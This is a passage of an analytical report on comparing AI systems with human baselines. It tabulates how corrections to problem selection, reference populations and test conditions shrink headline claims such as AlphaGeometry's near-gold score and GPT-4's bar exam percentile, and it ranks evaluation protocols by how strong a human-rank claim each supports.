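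Converting the competition results to the full benchmark widens the range further. Problems from the hardest of the three main difficulty tiers made up 70% of the competition but 40% of the benchmark. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the benchmark, the average team's score rose from 19% to about 30%, and the combined score rose from 35% to 52%.

The same reweighting gives o4-mini about 37%, although it scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that the competition's easier problems were unusually easy for their tiers. If reweighting inflates the human scores by the same factor, the true human scores would be closer to 15% and 27%. This correction is crude, but it suggests that Epoch AI's proposed human baseline of 30–50% for the full benchmark may be too high.

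More time might have raised the human scores. A team that worked on the problems one at a time would have had less than 12 minutes for each. Participants who answered a survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem alone, while o4-mini took 5–20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI expected AI systems to pass its human range by the end of 2025. The near tie with the teams applies only to o4-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken.

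## Which comparison protocols hold up across the cases

The tables below take one well-known result from each of the nine cases. The first covers the problems and the people, and the second covers the test conditions and what happened to the claim when somebody corrected one element of it.

| Case | Who chose the problems, and when | Selection | Reference population |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Olympiad juries; researchers later kept 30 | By subject and format | Average gold medallist since 2000 |
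| Full Olympiad paper, 2024 | The jury, before the contest | None | 609 contestants |
| Competitive programming (o1-ioi) | Contest organisers, before the contest | None | Contestants at the 2024 informatics Olympiad |
| Machine-learning engineering (MLE-bench) | Kaggle; researchers later picked 75 competitions | By relevance and format | Teams on old leaderboards |
| GPT-4 and the bar exam | Exam writers, before the test | None | Illinois candidates, February 2019 |
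| Blind comparisons (law professors) | Professors wrote them; researchers picked 40 before anyone answered | By question type | 16 volunteers |
| Medical licensing (ChatGPT) | Exam sponsors; researchers dropped some before and some after the test | By format and result | None, only a pass mark |
| Microsoft's diagnostic system | Journal editors, before the test | For difficulty | Generalist physicians |
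| GPQA Diamond (o1) | Benchmark builders, after people had answered | By result | Experts with PhDs |

| Case | Time and attempts | Tools | Grader | Effect of one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | People: 4.5 hours for three problems. AI: depends on hardware | AI got hand translations | People: Olympiad markers. AI: machine check | All problems counted: near gold average → just below bronze average |
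| Full Olympiad paper, 2024 | People: nine hours. AI: up to three days | AI got hand translations | Two former medallists | Human time limit: 28 points → 7 |
| Competitive programming | Ten hours each. People: 50 submissions. AI: 10,000 | Both could run code | Automatic tests | 50 submissions: gold → 49th percentile |
| Machine-learning engineering | People: often weeks. AI: best of eight 24-hour runs | AI had newer software | Automatic, on rebuilt test data | One run: medals in 34% → 17% of competitions |
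| Bar exam | People: 12 hours. AI: essay questions in parts | No books for people | AI essays: two of the paper's authors | First-time candidates: 90th → 62nd percentile |
| Law professors | People: three minutes per answer. AI: a word limit | One AI tool had the casebook | The professors, blind | Repeated questions allowed for: margin of error 1.6 → about 4.5 points |
| Medical licensing | One answer per question | ChatGPT saw text only | Two physicians | Unclear answers counted as wrong: 59% → 49% |
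| Diagnosis | No time limit; physicians were quick | No reference works for physicians | AI judge | References allowed: 3.7 → 2.3 times the physicians' accuracy |
| GPQA Diamond | One answer per question; experts' time unpublished | Experts' tools unpublished | Answer key | Expert score from the same questions: lead of 12 → about 7 points |

The comparisons on Olympiad geometry, licensing questions and GPQA Diamond were flawed because the problems had been filtered. The problem with GPT-4's bar exam percentile was the choice of people it was compared with. In the 2024 Olympiad, the informatics Olympiad, MLE-bench and Microsoft's test, the AI systems and humans worked under different conditions. The law professors' preference for AI answers is the only headline figure that stands unchanged, although it is less precise than it looked.

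The 2024 Olympiad result depended on the extra time. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaProof took two to three days for each of its three solutions, so only the 7 points for geometry fit within the contestants' time limit.

Every correction that changed a result made the AI look worse. People probably check flattering claims more eagerly than modest ones, and some uncorrected differences favoured the human competitors. For example, AlphaGeometry got no partial credit, and the agents on MLE-bench had a day for work that many Kaggle teams spent months on.

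*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that such claims can succeed by "quietly choosing a favorable reference class". It also argues, fairly, that developers who choose the benchmark for their own claims have too much authority, but that this is not evidence that their results are false.

Choosing the problems before seeing any answers, as the law study did, helps but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. AlphaGeometry's developers selected problems by a rule that didn't depend on whether the program solved them, and the rule still favoured the program.

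### How common the faults are

Nine famous claims can't show how common these problems are in AI research. The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters*, in which 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. If the two practices were independent, about 5% of papers would do both. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

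The review also notes that benchmark builders often reuse human exams, whose writers choose questions to suit people. If an exam bans calculators, for example, the writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers.

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to develop recommendations for human baselines, which they turned into a checklist and used to review 115 existing baselines. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI.

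Romero, Wei and colleagues summarise the main failings: samples that are small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty. All of these appear in the nine cases. Sixteen volunteers represented law professors, the physicians in Microsoft's comparison saw 56 cases while the system's headline score covered 304, and the law study's margins of error were calculated as if thousands of related judgements were independent.

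The checklist covers the design, execution and reporting of a baseline. For reporting, *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out concrete items that an evaluator can tick off:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them
- the human performance statistics
- the test conditions, including what resources people could use
- any differences between the people's test and the AI's
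- a reason for the choice of human statistic, if it is neither the mean nor the same statistic as the model's

The last item would reveal a comparison between one model's average and the combined score of eight teams. Under the standard, evaluators who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

Developers already follow parts of the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with it. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports. Each developer could improve its reports a good deal by adopting the recommended practices that the others already follow.

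Some published human scores are assumed rather than measured. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets the human score at 100% for a benchmark of office tasks and for household chores, because the designers chose tasks that people routinely do. The chart has a note explaining this, but anyone who copies the bars without the note will report a perfect human score that nobody measured. People surely make some mistakes even on routine office work.

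### What each remedy fixes

Testing systems on new contest problems under official rules addresses the most faults at once. The organisers choose the problems before any system runs, and a large group of people attempts the same ones. New problems also remove the need to trust a developer about training data. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's check that GPT-4 hadn't seen the bar exam questions. But few kinds of work have a contest. There is no Olympiad for contract law or medical diagnosis, and the mathematical one can no longer separate the best systems.

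Counting all the problems takes much less work, often only arithmetic, but it requires deciding what counts as one problem. According to *Newclid* (2024), a paper on a replacement for AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, the 30 items in AlphaGeometry's test come from 27 Olympiad problems, three of which AlphaGeometry's developers had split in two. AlphaGeometry's score of 25 out of 30 therefore isn't quite a count of exam questions, since a contestant with a perfect record would have solved 27.

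A crude computer baseline is useful alongside the human one. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a program that added points to the diagram at random solved 25 of the same 30 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry. A near-gold score on this set therefore doesn't prove that a system is good at finding the right construction. The gold-medal claim in the paper's title is based on its better method, which solved 28 problems from the same filtered set.

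Matching conditions is expensive when no contest supplies the human participants. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars.

Two people per task are too few for a useful percentile, as *AppSci-Bench* illustrated. Testing 20 people per task at the same rate would cost more than ten million dollars. Even then, if an AI system beat ten of the 20 on a task, its true percentile on that task could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70. Shorter tasks or pooled results would reduce the cost, but most research groups may be unable to afford a precise human rank on week-long work.

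Testing a system at several compute budgets takes the developer some computing time but no extra people. The AlphaProof paper reports scores this way for a set of past Olympiad problems that excludes geometry. It gives the budgets in TPU-days. One TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day, so 50 TPU-days could mean 50 chips running for one day.

| Average computing budget per problem | Problems solved |
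|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest and adds 25 percentage points, but the last tenfold increase adds only 4.4. The full table shows how much of the score comes from hardware, which a single figure of 58% would not. Results by subject are just as informative. At the largest budget, the system solved 72.6% of the algebra problems but 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, so testing it only on algebra would have made it look far stronger.

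Moshkov and colleagues published a similar record for a live contest, NVIDIA's entry at the 2026 Olympiad. Their curve plots the score against elapsed time and continues past the deadline. The better solution to problem 6 found after the deadline took another 890 GPU-hours, more than half the total for the six submitted proofs.

Neither curve shows a human rank at the longer budgets, because the contestants got no extra time. A full comparison would also need a curve of human scores at different time limits, as in METR's early tests on research tasks, where the time limit affected whether humans or AI agents scored higher.

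### A broad sample of adults

The remaining proposal changes the human comparison group. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, want to measure progress towards AGI across ten mental faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition. Each AI system would do a set of unpublished tasks for every faculty, and an independent party would audit the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults who finished secondary school would do the same tasks, and the system would get a percentile for each faculty instead of a single overall one.

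This design suits claims about "human-level" AI that don't specify a human comparison group, such as the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill. If a system fell below the median on even one faculty, the design would show that weakness, which an average across tasks could hide.

A sample of the general population can't replace a professional baseline. If one adult in 500 can solve a certain kind of problem, a sample of 1,000 will contain about two of them. A system that beats the other 998 could still be much worse than both. GPT-4's bar exam score would presumably have put it near the top of any general sample, though not of first-time candidates. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a good sample won't include the full range of human ability, and call for further scrutiny of any system that reaches the 99th percentile on everything.

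### Scales tied to the world population

Romero and colleagues go further and try to place test questions on a scale for all of humanity. They start with questions whose human success rates are public, mostly from school tests and reasoning tests. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on levels from 0 to 5. Language models then estimate what share of the world's population would answer the question correctly. The difficulty level is

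L = −log_B(p),

where p is that share and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, each extra level means that a tenth as many people succeed.

One example is a school mathematics question about walking speed, which 19% of the 15-year-olds in an international study answered correctly. If 19% of all people could answer it, its level would be −log₁₀(0.19) = 0.72. If a language model estimated that only 8% could, because many adults have forgotten their algebra, the level would be 1.10.

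A scale like this could make results from different tests comparable, since a level would mean the same thing in each. This only works if questions that are hard for people are also hard for AI. There is some evidence that they are. In *AppSci-Bench*, for example, human and agent scores had a correlation of about 0.81 across tasks, though there were only a handful of tasks.

The base differs greatly between abilities. Romero and colleagues estimate it at about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume, a measure that reflects how long a task takes a competent person. Level 3 would then mean about one person in 130 for knowledge and one in 33,000 for volume. For comprehension and spatial reasoning the base is close to 1, so questions rated harder are barely more difficult for people, and the scale can't separate strong from weak performance.

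The greater weakness is that language models supply the missing human data. Romero and colleagues tested this by giving models the success rate of one group, such as women or younger people, and asking for the rate of the whole sample. On a set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was about 0.5–0.7. The groups' unadjusted success rates correlated with the true rates at about 0.83, so the language models apparently made the figures worse on that test.

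Small errors also matter more at the top of the scale, where today's AI systems would be. If 4% of people can answer a question and a model estimates 1%, the error is only three percentage points, but it changes "one person in 25" to "one in 100". The check can also use only existing samples, and none of them is a random sample of humanity, so nobody knows how accurate the final step is.

Even a perfect scale wouldn't give percentiles directly. Suppose a different 1% of people can answer each of 100 questions, so each person can answer only one. A system that answers 50 of them outscores everyone, although answering any single question would only place it in the top 1%. For now, the method is more useful for sorting questions by difficulty than for ranking AI systems among people.

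### Ranking the protocols

The table orders the protocols by how strong a claim about human rank each can support.

| | Protocol | Strongest claim it supports | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live contest with official limits and marking | A place among that year's contestants | NVIDIA at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad |
| 2 | Many recruited people, same tasks and conditions | A percentile within a described group | Microsoft's test with references, in part |
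| 3 | Recent contest problems, official rules, run afterwards | An approximate contest place | o3 on the 2024 informatics Olympiad |
| 4 | All problems, compared with old human scores | Roughly level with an average medallist or candidate | AlphaGeometry2 on 50 items |
| 5 | Blind comparison of finished work | Graders prefer it to these people's work | Law professors; GDPval |
| 6 | Filtered problems, with human scores on the same ones | A comparison on that subset only | AlphaGeometry on 30 items; GPQA Diamond |
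| 7 | Human score from other problems or stricter conditions | The system solved these problems, with no human rank | The 2024 Olympiad; 10,000 submissions |

A live contest ranks above a recruited sample because its organisers have no stake in how the AI does and its contestants are trying to win, while volunteers in a study may not try as hard. But the order could reverse if the contest has few entrants or lets companies secretly withdraw poor results. For example, an employer would learn more from a sample of 200 engineers paid well to take part than from a contest with 12 finalists.

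Blind comparison is in fifth place only because a win rate isn't a rank. It may well be the best method for legal answers, slide decks and other work without an answer key. If each professional did enough tasks, it could also produce a percentile and would belong in second place.

Some claims could rank higher in this table at almost no cost. Martínez needed only published statistics to replace the February bar candidates with first-time takers, and counting ChatGPT's unclear answers as wrong took only simple arithmetic. Applying a time limit means recording when each answer was ready. Developers who skip these steps can't cite expense as a reason, as they reasonably can for not recruiting a hundred specialists.

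### When matching is the wrong aim

These protocols assume that people and AI should work under the same conditions. A hospital or a software company may instead want to know how a system performs at its own speed and price, with all its tools.

Burnell and colleagues partly support this view. They regard speed as an important result in its own right, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They also recommend testing whole systems with their built-in tools, because testing a model alone reveals little about the product people will use. They consider tests on real workflows essential before anyone deploys a system, whatever its cognitive scores.

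A system can rank below a professional and still be the better purchase. Suppose a professional charges $400 for a report. An AI system produces one for $5, an expert charges $40 to check it, and 30% of the reports are so poor that the professional has to start again. The average cost is 5 + 40 + 0.3 × 400 = $165, less than half the professional's fee. The system would still save money if only one report in eight were usable, provided that the checker catches every bad one. If the checker misses bad reports and each does thousands of dollars of damage, the saving can disappear.

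METR's trial of two AI assistants compared two groups of people, so the result doesn't depend on how a machine is matched to a person, such as how many processors equal one human brain. The newer assistant made its users about 1.8 times as fast on the task, a figure an employer can use directly.

These are good reasons to run tests under natural conditions, but the conditions have to be natural for the people as well as the AI. Physicians can normally consult reference works and colleagues, and mathematicians normally have more than four and a half hours. The 2024 Olympiad comparison and Microsoft's first study gave the people and the AI different conditions and didn't let the people work as they normally would.

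A test under natural conditions also supports claims that are useful to a buyer without a percentile, such as "produces an acceptable report for $165." To claim "gold medal" or "top 10%," evaluators still have to test the AI under the limits that applied to the human competitors.
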